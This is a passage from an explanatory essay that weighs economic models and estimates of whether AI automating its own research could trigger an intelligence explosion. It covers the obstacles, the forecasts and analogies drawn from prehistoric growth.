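Here s is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when existing algorithms are 1% better, with everything else unchanged. Similarly, h is the percentage by which it speeds up when AI capability is 1% higher, and c is the percentage by which 1% better algorithms raise capability. In industries from farming to semiconductors, s is well below 1 because discoveries get harder to make. Steady progress therefore takes more and more researchers. For an intelligence explosion, the effect through AI capability, h times c, has to make up the difference between s and 1.

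To put numbers in, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three terms that are easier to estimate:

returns to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency, so the middle term must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point.

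Claude Opus 4.8, made by the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The condition would hold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clearly positive effect on engineers' productivity. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 9% compounded 16 times is about fourfold. A gain of 15% per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive.

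Even 9% is probably too high. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an exaggeration. They also cite a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2% to 4% per point. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and recent improvements have probably helped research more than earlier ones.

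Chan and colleagues, in a paper also published in September 2026, focus more on what would happen once AI did all AI research. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less, which doesn't require anything to become infinite.

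Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that if expert-level AI systems cost about as much to run as today's, one company's present computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Progress would then keep accelerating if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. If r is below 1, discoveries get harder faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows.

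The cited estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Several obstacles could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. If experiments need more computing power as the largest models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't produce an explosion. Useful training data may run short in fields such as biology, where testing an idea takes slow or costly real-world work. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and training runs take months. Chan and colleagues think AI could overcome these obstacles, but describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect.

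The two papers agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 9%, against a threshold of 15% per point that assumes returns to research of 1. If we use returns of 1.2 to 1.9 instead, the threshold falls to between 13% and 8%, and 9% is just enough to pass the lowest value. This is only a rough check, because the studies behind the two figures for returns may measure research effort differently, but it makes the finding much less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests.

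A self-sustaining acceleration could also stop early. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model whose cost is the sum of the costs of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two cost the same at first, making one free would double overall efficiency, and progress would then stall. The doubling is a level effect, like a farm's saving from cheaper iron tools. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others.

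Faster AI research need not speed up economic growth either. AI systems can practise most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and much of mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think these narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. An intelligence explosion could then begin without any of the doublings of world output that Christiano's definition requires. The rest of the economy can also hold AI back. In the first three months of 2026, for example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

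Forecasts vary widely, as this evidence would lead us to expect. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast answers a different question, since AI could build a successor without progress becoming three times as fast.

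*When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to forecast the course of automated AI research. Most of that evidence comes from what AI companies choose to publish.

### What prehistory adds

Prehistory is most useful as evidence against the claim that growth rates can't change by a large factor. At the estimated ice-age rate, population would have taken nearly 100,000 years to double, while world output now doubles in about 20 years. Growth has therefore become thousands of times faster, whether or not farming, copper or iron contributed.

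Kremer's loop is an example of feedback that may have run for thousands of years and then broken. A shortage of computing power, data or electricity could break the loop in AI research too. The historical case doesn't show that this will happen, but it is a good reason to look for the input most likely to run short instead of assuming that a loop will keep going once it starts.

The archaeological record also contains long delays. In northern China, for example, most of the population growth that followed the first millet fields came 3,000 years or more later. The delay for AI should be far shorter, but the date when AI systems first did useful research may still be a poor guide to when, or whether, progress accelerates.

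We can't derive the probability or speed of an intelligence explosion from prehistory. Someone who knew nothing about AI could reasonably use past growth modes as a first guess, but that guess would have to range from days to no change at all. Evidence about AI research should quickly outweigh it. Even proof that iron had doubled the growth rate of every society that adopted it would not change any of the three terms in Cunningham and colleagues' condition.

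AI companies could narrow the uncertainty about those terms by publishing a few figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI systems produce.
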